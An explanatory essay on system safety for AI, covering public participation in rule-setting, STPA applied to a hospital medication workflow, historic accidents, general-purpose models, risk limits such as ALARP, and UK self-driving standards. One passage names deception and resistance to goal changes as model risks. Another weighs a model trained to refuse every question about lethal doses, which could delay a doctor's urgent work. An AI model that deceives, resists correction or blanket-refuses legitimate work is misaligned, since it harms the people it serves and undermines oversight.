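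The effect on Anthropic's products was smaller. The company took a principle on respect for disability rights from this research and added it to those it used for Claude 3, a family of chatbots released in 2024. The selection method also avoided the hardest disputes, because it was unlikely to select a statement that divided the opinion groups.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways for the public to help set rules for AI. In 2025 it reported a survey in which more than 1,000 people from 19 countries judged chatbot responses. The company compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found broad agreement. Where people disagreed with the document, OpenAI made some changes and declined others. The public could influence the rules, but OpenAI kept the power to decide which suggestions to adopt.

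### Delay, capture and panels

Participation can be very slow. Caputo describes how American regulators took three years to change one limit on fine particles in the air. They had to process 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation. Delay also favours whoever benefits from the existing rule. While the kidney debate continued, patients kept receiving organs under the rules participants wanted to replace.

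A deadline helps, but someone has to set it. In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) proposes a process for policymakers that separates agreeing on procedures, debating what matters and making an accountable decision. Caputo thinks AI could shorten the work by grouping similar comments, so officials could answer each argument once and still see how many people made it.

AI also makes it easier to distort a consultation. Caputo warns that interest groups can flood an agency with synthetic comments and that rich participants can buy better tools. The agency, too, could use AI to present its preferred option favourably. He suggests checking that commenters are real people and requiring agencies to present the best case for credible alternatives. Dobbe and colleagues add that organisations can adopt participatory methods for show. One way to detect this is to ask, before the consultation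 starts, which decisions it could change.

Choosing a panel at random prevents organisers from picking their supporters but can leave out small groups. If 5 per cent of applicants have a disability that affects how they use a form, a random panel of twelve has a 54 per cent chance of including none of them. A panel of 1,000 would include about 50, but the other 950 could outvote them. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but must first decide which groups matter. They must also decide who counts as affected. A benefits model affects applicants most strongly, but taxpayers pay for it, and it may also affect future applicants, who can't yet take part.

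Majorities can also seriously harm a few people, such as pedestrians when car owners vote for late braking. Discussion may make the owners more considerate, but it can't guarantee that. Some people think certain values always take priority in a conflict, however much of the other value is at stake. The philosopher James Griffin calls this "trumping", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*. A legal right can protect such a value by limiting what a panel may decide, as age discrimination law did for kidney allocation. A court or legislature must then define the right, so the panel shares its authority with them.

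Finally, a panel that can't reach consensus needs a rule for combining its members' views, and Arrow's theorem applies to panels as much as to reward models. Deliberation can sometimes help by getting members to agree that the options lie along one line. Suppose five members discuss the benefits office's threshold and still favour 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, but each prefers thresholds closer to their own favourite. The middle choice, 0.3, then beats every alternative in a majority vote. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for any set of rankings, and this agreement excludes the combinations of rankings that create cycles.

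That solution may fail when members care about several things at once, such as privacy, accuracy and cost. Someone must also choose the voting rule beforehand, and in WeBuildAI the researchers chose it.

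## The view that safety belongs to the whole system

Suppose a panel of applicants and taxpayers decides that the benefits office should investigate people only when the model estimates a greater than 0.3 chance that they need investigating. Caseworkers used to read each flagged file and drop the obvious mistakes, but a new manager counts how many files they close, so they stop reading them. More people now face a wrongful investigation, although nobody has changed the threshold.

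Many safety engineers see safety as a property of the whole sociotechnical system. On this view, if someone settles a trade-off by adjusting only the model, the rest of the system may undo the result.

### Accidents as a loss of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the best-known version of this view in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Accident investigators had traditionally traced a chain of events back to a root cause. Leveson objects that they tend to stop at a broken part or an operator's mistake, and so miss the conditions that made the accident likely. Engineers also use this chain model to estimate the risk of future accidents, by multiplying together the chances that each part will fail.

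Multiplying the failure rates of successive checks gives the system's failure rate only if the failures are independent. Suppose the benefits model makes a serious mistake in 1 file in 100, a caseworker overlooks 1 mistake in 50, and a supervisor overlooks 1 in 50 of those that remain. A mistake should then get through once in 250,000 files. But if the caseworker has learned to trust the model, and the supervisor trusts the caseworker, each may overlook 3 mistakes in 10. Mistakes then get through about once in 1,100 files, or 225 times as often, even though the model's error rate is the same.

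An analyst could allow for this dependence only if they knew how much the trust had grown. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Leveson regards such probabilities as unknowable. That seems too strong for a valve with a long service record, but it is a fair warning about people working with new software.

Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) explains accidents as failures of control. A system is safe while its behaviour is kept within limits called safety constraints, such as "the beam must not fire at full strength without its shield". A circuit, an operator, a company rule or a law can enforce a constraint. If nothing does, an accident can follow even when every part has worked as its designers intended. Safety is therefore *emergent*, meaning that it arises from how the parts affect one another and cannot be found by inspecting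 them one at a time.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and lists what any controller needs: a goal that includes the constraints, the power to act, a way to observe the process it controls, and a model of that process. Leveson finds that accidents often happen when the model doesn't match the process.

Dobbe's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, based partly on a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes. The system used information it should not have, and it did not model how an accusation would affect a family. Dobbe thinks that if officials had modelled those effects, they could have written constraints against unjustified accusations and given families a proper way to dispute accusations.

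### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated patients with either a weak electron beam or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target. Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the machine in 1993 and found that it had massively overdosed six people, some of whom died, between June 1985 and January 1987. In one type of accident, the operator chose the wrong mode and corrected it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but the machine fired the strong beam without the target in place.

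The software of an earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same flaw. It caused no overdoses there, because separate hardware circuits cut off the beam and the flaw only blew fuses. The manufacturer left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software, and the same flaw then caused lethal overdoses. In its safety analysis, the manufacturer had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. Kroll and colleagues add that overconfidence in the design led operators and regulators to discount the incidents as they happened.

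In the Boeing 737 MAX, software that did what its specification required helped to cause two crashes, which killed 346 people. The software pushed the aircraft's nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019 the sensor gave false readings, and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing had offered the system's good record in a military tanker as sufficient evidence of its safety. But the airliner's version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about these differences. The crashes show that a system's good record in one aircraft can be weak evidence of its safety in another. They don't show that accidents can happen without a failed part, because the sensor failed.

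A system can also be safe when one of its parts is unreliable. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, points out that weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation copes because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. But a perfectly accurate facial recognition system is dangerous in the hands of a government that wants to persecute a minority.

Improving one part can make the whole system worse. Suppose a hospital's software gets 2 per cent of doses wrong, and nurses know this and catch 95 per cent of the errors. Patients then get the wrong dose 1 time in 1,000. If the supplier cuts the error rate to 0.5 per cent, but the nurses relax and catch only 60 per cent of the errors, patients get the wrong dose 2 times in 1,000. These figures are invented, but Kroll and colleagues note that people who merely stand by as a backup to automation tend to become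 complacent and lose track of what is going on.

### Four steps on a hospital ward

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns Leveson's account into a procedure for finding hazards before anyone gets hurt. Leveson and John Thomas published a handbook for it in 2018, and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) summarises its four steps. An analyst could apply STPA to a hospital ward where software reads a patient's records and drafts medication orders. A nurse confirms, edits or rejects each draft, and a drug cabinet releases whatever she confirms.

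The analysts first ask stakeholders which losses they can't accept. Here the stakeholders name injury from a wrong drug or dose, injury from treatment that comes too late, and disclosure of private records.

The analysts next identify the hazards. One is an active order for a dose outside the patient's safe range. They concentrate on the order because whether it injures the patient also depends on things the hospital can't control, such as how well her kidneys work. A wrong draft is not yet a hazard, because the nurse can still reject it. Another hazard is that an urgent patient has no active order for the drug she needs.

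The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint that rules it out. No order outside the safe range may become active, and an urgent patient must have a valid order within, say, 30 minutes. The analysts also add fallbacks. If an unsafe order does become active, staff must cancel it before the patient gets the drug.

In the second step the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what each controller learns in return.

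| Controller | What it can do | What it learns in return |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approve the software or order its withdrawal | Incident reports, audits |
| Hospital management | Set staffing and the rules for confirming drafts | Incident reports, waiting times |
| Nurse | Confirm, edit or reject drafts; cancel orders | The draft, the chart, the patient's condition |
| Drafting software | Propose a drug, dose and time | Records, test results |

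The drawing can expose problems before anyone looks for faults. This one shows that nobody tells the software's supplier or the management how often nurses correct a draft. The order of the rows is also open to question. The software is placed below the nurse because she may reject its drafts, but if management required her to accept them, the software would be controlling her. Rismani and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a real system that warns doctors about infections.

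The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, of which there are four kinds in STPA. For the nurse's power to confirm and cancel orders, they might look like this.

| What goes wrong with the action | Example | Loss it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | She does not confirm an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis | Injury from delay |
| It happens when it should not | She confirms ten times the intended dose | Injury from a wrong dose |
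| It comes too early or too late | She confirms insulin before the latest blood-sugar result arrives | Injury from a wrong dose |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | She leaves a repeating opioid order active after the patient's breathing slows | Injury from a wrong dose |

In the last step, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose a child comes from a clinic that recorded the child's weight as 66 pounds (30 kilograms), but the hospital's form stores it as 66 kilograms. The software allows 15 milligrams of paracetamol per kilogram and drafts an order for 990 milligrams instead of 450. The nurse's screen shows the dose but not the weight. She has confirmed hundreds of correct drafts this month, and management wants each one cleared within a minute, so she confirms this one too.

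The software calculated correctly and the nurse followed the procedure. An inquiry looking for a root cause might still blame her because she pressed the button. STPA produces requirements for several parts of the system. The form must record units, the screen must show the weight, the cabinet must refuse doses above a limit for the child's age, and management must give nurses enough time to check.

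### When two losses conflict

The analysts might also suggest that a pharmacist check the drafts. This would catch wrong doses, but patients would wait longer. Suppose the hospital expects these numbers of injuries each year.

| Rule | Injuries from wrong doses | Injuries from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 20 | 5 |
| Pharmacist also checks the riskiest drugs | 10 | 7 |
| Pharmacist also checks every drug | 8 | 14 |

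Each stricter rule prevents more injuries from wrong doses but causes more from delay. Checking the riskiest drugs prevents ten injuries from wrong doses and causes two from delay, so it is worthwhile unless an injury from delay is more than five times as bad as one from a wrong dose. Extending the check to every drug prevents two more and causes seven more, which makes sense only if an injury from a wrong dose is at least three and a half times as bad as one from delay. Most people would probably check only the riskiest drugs, but a hospital where delays are often fatal and wrong doses rarely are could reasonably rely on the nurse alone.

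Using STPA led the hospital to name delay as a loss before anyone designed a check, and to connect the check to both kinds of injury. A team that had set out only to reduce wrong doses would have had a pharmacist check everything and reported success. But none of STPA's four steps determines how many injuries of one kind are worth accepting to prevent an injury of the other kind.

A constraint can also contain an unstated exchange rate. Whoever chose the hospital's 30-minute limit had already given some weight to delay, because a 60-minute limit would have left time for more checks. That judgment is easy to miss because "within 30 minutes" sounds like a medical fact.

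Rismani and colleagues observe that writing down the losses makes stakeholders discuss which harms to prioritize and creates a need for agreement. STPA has no procedure for reaching that agreement, so the hospital's stakeholders would have to vote, bargain or defer to someone with the authority to decide.

Kroll and colleagues distinguish safety, which aims to eliminate defined losses, from risk management, which accepts some losses in exchange for benefits. Elimination is the right aim when designers can simply remove a hazard, for instance by storing every weight in kilograms. When removing one hazard makes another worse, the hospital must also decide how much of each risk to tolerate.

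### Lessons for AI

Dobbe's 2022 chapter turns seven of Leveson's lessons into advice on AI.

| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's advice |
|---|---|
| Reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system |
| Accidents involve the whole system, and a chain of events can't describe them | State safety constraints and decide who must enforce each one |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Describe each controller's goal, powers, feedback and model of the process |
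| An operator's error is a product of the operator's surroundings | Keep designers', operators' and affected people's understanding of the system in line |
| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include the software and its suppliers in the hazard analysis |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Watch for the drift with audits, investigations and incident reports |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Make it safe for people to report problems |

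The fourth lesson applies to every AI product that relies on a person to catch its mistakes. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. American accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because that person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

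Leveson recommends designing systems for how people actually behave. This means giving operators more than one way to keep the system safe, letting them act in small steps, and making mistakes visible while there is still time to reverse them. On the ward, the nurse should be able to cancel an order after confirming it, and the screen should show her what she has just confirmed.

Drift, the subject of the sixth lesson, is harder to see because nothing breaks. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen found that defences tend to erode predictably when an organisation is under pressure to cut costs. If a month passes without an incident, the hospital may cut the minute for checking a draft to 45 seconds, then to 30, with each cut looking safe because the one before it did no visible harm.

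Public bodies may not be looking for these problems. In *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos and colleagues (2024) interviewed public professionals and compared the risks they described with those that systems theory would predict. The interviewees did not mention explicit safety goals and constraints, control structures or the drift towards higher risk, among other things. People may deal with a risk without mentioning it to an interviewer, but a constraint has to be stated before anyone can check whether a system keeps to it.

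### Three trials and six old mistakes

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three systems that use machine learning. A Dutch team was designing one to warn doctors about infections in premature babies, and a Canadian team was developing another to adjust insulin doses automatically. The third was a group of image generators that artists use to plan videos. The researchers read about the projects and consulted developers, and for the image generators they also held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. They drew three control diagrams for each case.

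They concluded that the four steps carried over to AI with small changes. Some of the unsafe actions they found were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump that fails to release enough insulin. Others were poor design decisions or misuse, or came from teams that did not communicate. People who built a model repeatedly had no way to send feedback to those who had collected its data, a problem that examining the model alone would probably not reveal.

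The trials show that analysts can apply STPA to AI, but the researchers did not compare harm before and after, so the trials don't show whether it makes AI safer. The method also leaves open which losses to list and how to weigh them. For the infection alert, the list contains the death or injury of a baby, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and loss of privacy. Nobody thinks these are equally bad, but the list doesn't rank them. The researchers drew on a published paper and a meeting with the project's developer and data scientist. Parents might have added needless blood tests to the list.

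Kroll and colleagues studied past disasters and found six mistakes that the AI industry is repeating: organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators or users. Silicon Valley Bank is their example of suppressed bad news. Its own stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt it. The bank changed the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later bond losses set off the run that destroyed it.

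These histories are better at suggesting what to look for than at proving what causes disasters. A researcher who studies only disasters will find plenty of rushed work, but many organisations rush for years without a disaster. Kroll and colleagues also recognise that a period without accidents doesn't show that a system is safe. They call for research into whether audits, documentation and similar practices reduce harm.

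Kroll and colleagues take one of their more hopeful examples from large technology companies, which use an "error budget" to keep websites running. If a company decides that a service should work 99.9 per cent of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, engineers can delay new features until the service is more stable. The standard textbook claims that this "removes the politics" from negotiations between the engineers who maintain the service and those who want to change it. Kroll and colleagues reply that it only relocates and formalises the politics, because leaders still choose the target and can usually override it. Even so, agreeing on the target in advance gives engineers a limit to cite when a manager wants to launch anyway.

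### Is STPA better than the older methods?

Evidence on this question is thin. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set aside five older methods before their study began. These include fault trees, which trace an accident back to the parts that failed, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each part could fail. Carlucci and colleagues argue that such methods can miss hazards that arise from interactions between parts that have not failed, but they did not test this by running the older methods on the same case.

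In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019), Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to a system that helps cars avoid collisions and found similar results. This is only one case, but it suggests that a careful team can find interaction hazards with an older method such as FMEA.

Carlucci and colleagues compared STPA with two other methods that look at whole systems. With one, which checks whether a published plan is complete, they found duties that the plan gave to nobody. With STPA, they found actions that would come too late to help. With the third, which studies how ordinary work varies, they showed how safeguards could wear down without any part failing. A hospital that ran only STPA might therefore miss some unassigned duties and some safeguards that could wear down this way.

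### The dispute over general-purpose models

The examples so far each have a known setting, but a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, may be used in a hospital, a bank and a school. In a 2025 brief, Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He argues that engineers can state safety goals only for a particular setting, and then work out what those goals require of the model, so a model built for every setting has no such goals to start from.

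Dobbe also cites what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limit like the strength of steel in a bridge, so designers keep adding functions until nobody understands what the software should do. Dobbe suggests that simpler models, or no AI at all, will often be better for safety-critical work.

Dobbe was responding to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which had 96 expert contributors and dealt mainly with technical ways to reduce risk. The report acknowledged that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. This did not surprise Dobbe, because the methods aim to make a model's outputs more reliable, which he considers different from making a system safe. Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions of risk "from AI" itself, especially when such questions draw attention away from how the parts of a real system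 interact.

Researchers who work on the models have a good reply, which is that some dangerous abilities and tendencies stay with a model wherever it is used. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a body of work that locates the danger in what a model can do and proposes limiting those abilities. It also quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible sources of risk. If a model tends to deceive people, every hospital, bank and school that uses it has that problem. If it can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, a hospital's rules won't help, because the person who asks may be nowhere near the hospital. Anyone who can download the model can also run it with no nurse, manager or filter to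 check its use.

The principles of system safety partly support this reply. In a 2022 chapter, Dobbe advises analysts to draw the boundary to include conditions that designers have some control over, and the developer controls how the model is trained. Kroll and colleagues prefer designs that remove a hazard over controls that only contain it. A chemical plant becomes safer in this way when it switches to a less toxic solvent, and a developer does something similar by removing a dangerous ability from a model.

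Making a model less dangerous for the public doesn't make it safe, and can make it worse in other settings. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse all questions about lethal doses. This may protect a suicidal teenager, but it could also delay a doctor who is treating a poisoned child. The developer has then settled this trade-off for every hospital that uses the model, though it knows nothing about most of them. It could offer hospitals a version without the restriction, but then it must decide who counts as a hospital and how to keep that version from spreading.

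Dobbe is therefore right that nobody can certify a model as safe for every use, but developers can still reduce dangers that appear in many settings. Each setting also needs its own analysis. STPA does not determine whether to build the model. Barrett and colleagues state that their framework, which is based on STPA, addresses neither alignment nor whether developers should train or deploy more capable systems.

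### Who draws the boundary

Analysts have to decide what counts as part of the system, and their decision can favour one side. Kroll and colleagues recall that the American car industry used to discuss safety in terms of engineering, education and enforcement. "Engineering" meant the design of roads, and the other two concerned the behaviour of drivers, so the discussion left out the design of cars. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) brought car design into the discussion by drawing attention to the "second collision", when people hit the interior of their own car. Manufacturers could soften this collision with seat belts. Counting the car as part of the system shifted responsibility, and part of the cost, to the manufacturers.

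The hospital faces a similar choice. If it draws the boundary around the ward, a slower checking process harms only patients already in bed, but if it includes the emergency department, the process also harms people waiting for a bed. Carlucci and colleagues drew their boundary around a single company and treated harm to society as a loss for a different, higher-level stakeholder. This kept their analysis manageable, but a company that followed their example could finish the exercise without thinking much about outsiders.

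Drawing the system's boundary widely can make it harder to hold anyone responsible. If the clinic, the form, the software, the nurse and the management all contributed to the child's overdose, everyone involved can blame someone or something else, and could use Leveson's lesson about blame as an excuse. Dobbe answers that system safety has helped organisations to define individual responsibility, and Rismani and colleagues value STPA because it traces each harm to whoever could have prevented it. This works only if someone is responsible for each constraint and has the power and time to enforce it. The hospital can hold someone responsible for recording weights in kilograms, but it would struggle to show that anyone had broken a rule to "promote a culture of safety".

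Rismani and colleagues admit that the analysts' views and values also affect the result. Dobbe warns that these methods always redraw or reinforce power relations, and he wants vulnerable people to be included. If patients join the ward's analysis, they may name losses that the staff overlooked, but they will still need a way to settle disagreements with the staff and with each other.

No hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts would find different hazards from the same sources. They used a language model to suggest ways losses could occur, and they describe the results as candidates, not a complete list. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report two further concerns from a discussion at Stanford: that STPA may obscure some losses because it assumes people already know which ones they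 care about, and that it may work poorly for chatbots, which can receive almost any question and give almost any answer.

Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people will mistake passing it for being safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that accidents arise from complexity itself, which would mean that an added control can create new ways for a system to fail. Leveson answers that a control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model.

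The pharmacist's check needs this kind of attention. The hospital expected checking every drug to prevent twelve injuries a year from wrong doses, but it assumed nurses would keep checking as carefully as before. If they relax because a pharmacist will look again, the check will prevent fewer injuries and patients will still wait longer. The hospital can find out by recording how many errors nurses catch before and after the change.

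## Can engineers decide how much risk is tolerable, and for whom?

No matter how the hospital arranges its checks, some patients will get a wrong dose and others will wait too long. Someone has to judge whether the remaining harm is low enough for the software to stay in use. Engineers in older industries routinely make such judgements and often express them as numbers.

There is a good case for letting engineers decide how much risk is tolerable. The public can't vote on every valve in a reactor, and engineers know how valves fail and what a better one costs. A numerical limit applies equally to every project, whether or not the project is popular. It can also protect a minority. The ten pedestrians who lost the vote on late braking would fare better under a rule that capped the risk anyone could face, however many minutes the car owners would save.

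### What two well-known limits measure

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges the risk from accidents at a nuclear site against two levels. A person's chance of dying from radiation released in an accident should be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Once it is below 1 in 1,000,000 a year, inspectors need not press for further improvements.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites both levels but gives the unit as "per plant-year". ONR's targets are for the risk to one person. If 50,000 people each faced a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, accidents at the plant would kill five of them a year on average. A limit of one death per 10,000 years of a plant's operation would be 50,000 times stricter. ONR has a separate target for accidents that kill 100 people or more.

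In American aviation, each system failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. This limit does not cover the total chance of a crash, which also depends on things like the crew and the weather.

European guidance explains where the same limit came from. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight-hours, and faulty systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new aircraft should do no worse, which allowed one serious accident from faulty systems per ten million flight-hours. They then assumed, "arbitrarily" as the guidance puts it, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, and gave each a hundredth of the allowed rate.

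The division is arithmetic, but choosing "no worse than before" as the limit is a decision about how much harm to tolerate. Because the limit is a rate, it also allows the number of accidents to double if airlines fly twice as many hours.

### How experts justified their limits

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring tolerable risk from the risks people have long lived with. He assumed that society reaches a reasonable balance between a technology's risks and benefits by trial and error. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the money value of the benefits and found that people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. Accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk.

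People may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. Someone who lives beside a polluting factory because the rent is low hasn't shown that the pollution is acceptable. If regulators copy the pattern of risks people have put up with in the past, they may preserve its unfair parts.

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to indicate an acceptable level of risk for each. The members thought most of the current risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption. They would accept more risk from more beneficial activities, but their answers also depended on qualities such as how familiar a risk was and how much people dreaded it.

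Members of one civic organisation are a poor sample of the public, and people answering a questionnaire can ask for more safety without giving anything up. Even with a perfect sample, the two methods could give different results. A regulator who followed Starr would leave many limits alone, while one who followed the survey would tighten them. The two regulators could agree on every death rate and still differ over whether behaviour or considered opinion should count.

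British regulators combine limits with a duty to keep reducing risk. Employers must make risks as low as reasonably practicable, a rule known as ALARP. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal interpreted "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If C is the cost, B is the value of the harm prevented and D is the factor at which disproportion becomes gross, the employer may refuse only when

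C > D × B.

Suppose a £10 million valve would prevent two deaths over a plant's lifetime, and officials value preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is £4 million, so the valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the plant may refuse the valve only if it costs more than D times the benefit. It costs 2.5 times the benefit, so the plant may refuse it if D is 2 but must fit it if D is 10. The law sets no value for D, but at an inquiry in the 1980s the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggested about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

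HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) set the range in which the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle mainly applies. For the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. HSE judged that the limit should be ten times stricter for people who have a risk imposed on them for the good of society. It justified the lower level on the grounds that the risk of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year, so an extra one in a million adds very little.

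An engineer can estimate whether a plant meets its risk limits for workers and the public, but nothing in engineering shows that the public's limit should be ten times stricter rather than five or fifty.

### What the standards say about tolerable risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which tells committees how to write about safety in international standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It defines tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, similarly defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

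By these definitions, engineers can't establish that a product is safe by measuring the product alone. They also need to know how much risk society accepts. Neither definition explains how to find this out, or whose values count when people disagree.

Standards committees already answer part of this question. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid harm. A table converts the three ratings into a level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest safety measures. The level can drop from D to C if the severity falls by one step, from injuries that people may not survive to severe ones that they probably will, or if the situation becomes one step rarer. The table therefore sets a trade-off between severity and frequency, which a carmaker adopts by following the standard.

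Using the committee's table prevents each manufacturer from choosing the exchange rate that suits its own car. But the definition makes society's values the test, so evidence that the public weighs severity differently would be a reason to revise the table.

### The same ten deaths, shared differently

Suppose two designs each cause ten expected deaths a year and are otherwise alike. One spreads the risk over 10 million people, who each face a 1 in 1 million chance of death a year. The other puts it on 100,000 people, who each face a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected total alone gives no reason to prefer either design.

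| Rule | Design it favours |
|---|---|
| Minimise total deaths | Neither |
| Let nobody face more than 1 in 100,000 a year | Wide |
| Give priority to the people who are worst off | Depends on who they are |
| Impose risk only on people who consent | Depends on who has agreed |

A limit on individual risk protects people from bearing too much risk for the benefit of others, but it does not account for how many people bear it. The wide design could cause 100 deaths a year and still meet the limit in the table, because each person's risk would be 1 in 100,000, while the narrow design would fail even if it caused only two deaths a year. A regulator that applied this limit alone could approve the design that kills 50 times as many people. This is a good reason to also have a target for large accidents, as ONR does.

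Giving priority to the worst off can favour either design, depending on whether people's other risks are counted. If they are not, it seems to favour the wide design, whose most exposed person faces a hundredth of the risk faced by the most exposed person in the narrow one. But suppose the 10 million people in the wide design include miners who already have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying at work each year, while the narrow design affects only office workers whose other risks come to 1 in 10,000. The narrow design doubles the office workers' risk to 2 in 10,000, still far below the miners' risk. Someone who wants to avoid adding to the miners' risk will choose the narrow design.

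Which design is better may depend on who has consented to the risk. If the 100,000 people are mountaineers who read about the danger and bought the product anyway, they have a weaker complaint than 10 million bystanders whom nobody asked. If they live beside a plant and can't afford to move, their complaint is stronger than the bystanders'. Payment could make consent easier to obtain. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.2 million for each expected death, a fair price would be $13.20 per person for the wide design and $1,320 for the narrow one. The total is $132 million either way, but asking 10 million people for permission is hard, and some of the 100,000 might refuse at any price.

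### The careful and competent driver

Britain is now deciding how safe self-driving vehicles must be. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. "Careful and competent" is the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026).

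Cars that are safer per mile can still increase the total number of injuries. Suppose self-driving cars replaced all others and caused 20 per cent fewer injuries per mile, but people travelled 30 per cent farther because they were so convenient. Total injuries would rise by 4 per cent, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, describes how the safety standard developed. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had asked the public whether a vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. All respondents thought the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions therefore recommended that a minister publish the standard.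 When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

Since the Act had already ruled out anything lower, the department considered whether to require more than careful and competent driving. It decided against this for three reasons. Nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. A draft United Nations regulation uses the same benchmark, so a stricter British one would create extra work for developers. The department also expected a higher standard to delay the vehicles and their road safety benefits.

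The argument from delay is reasonable, but its strength depends on how long the delay is. Suppose human drivers in a region cause 100 deaths a year, self-driving vehicles at the lower standard would cause 80, and vehicles at a higher standard would cause 60. Over ten years, the lower standard leads to 800 deaths. The higher one leads to 760 if it delays the vehicles by four years, and to 840 if it delays them by six. The two standards break even at a delay of five years, but the department gave no estimate of the delay, so readers can't tell whether it expected a shorter or longer one.

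The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early British fleets will be too small to show whether they have met one. Collision records are unreliable in some areas, and the figures would arrive only after the minister had authorised the vehicles. The draft instead sets out ten principles, mostly about behaviour that examiners can observe. Self-driving vehicles should:

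1. Obey traffic laws and the Highway Code.
2. Maintain control at all times.
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards.
4. Adapt to road and weather conditions.
5. Behave predictably.
6. Improve road safety for all.
7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision.
8. Interact safely with emergency services.
9. Drive themselves only within the limits of their design.
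10. Suit the territory where they operate.

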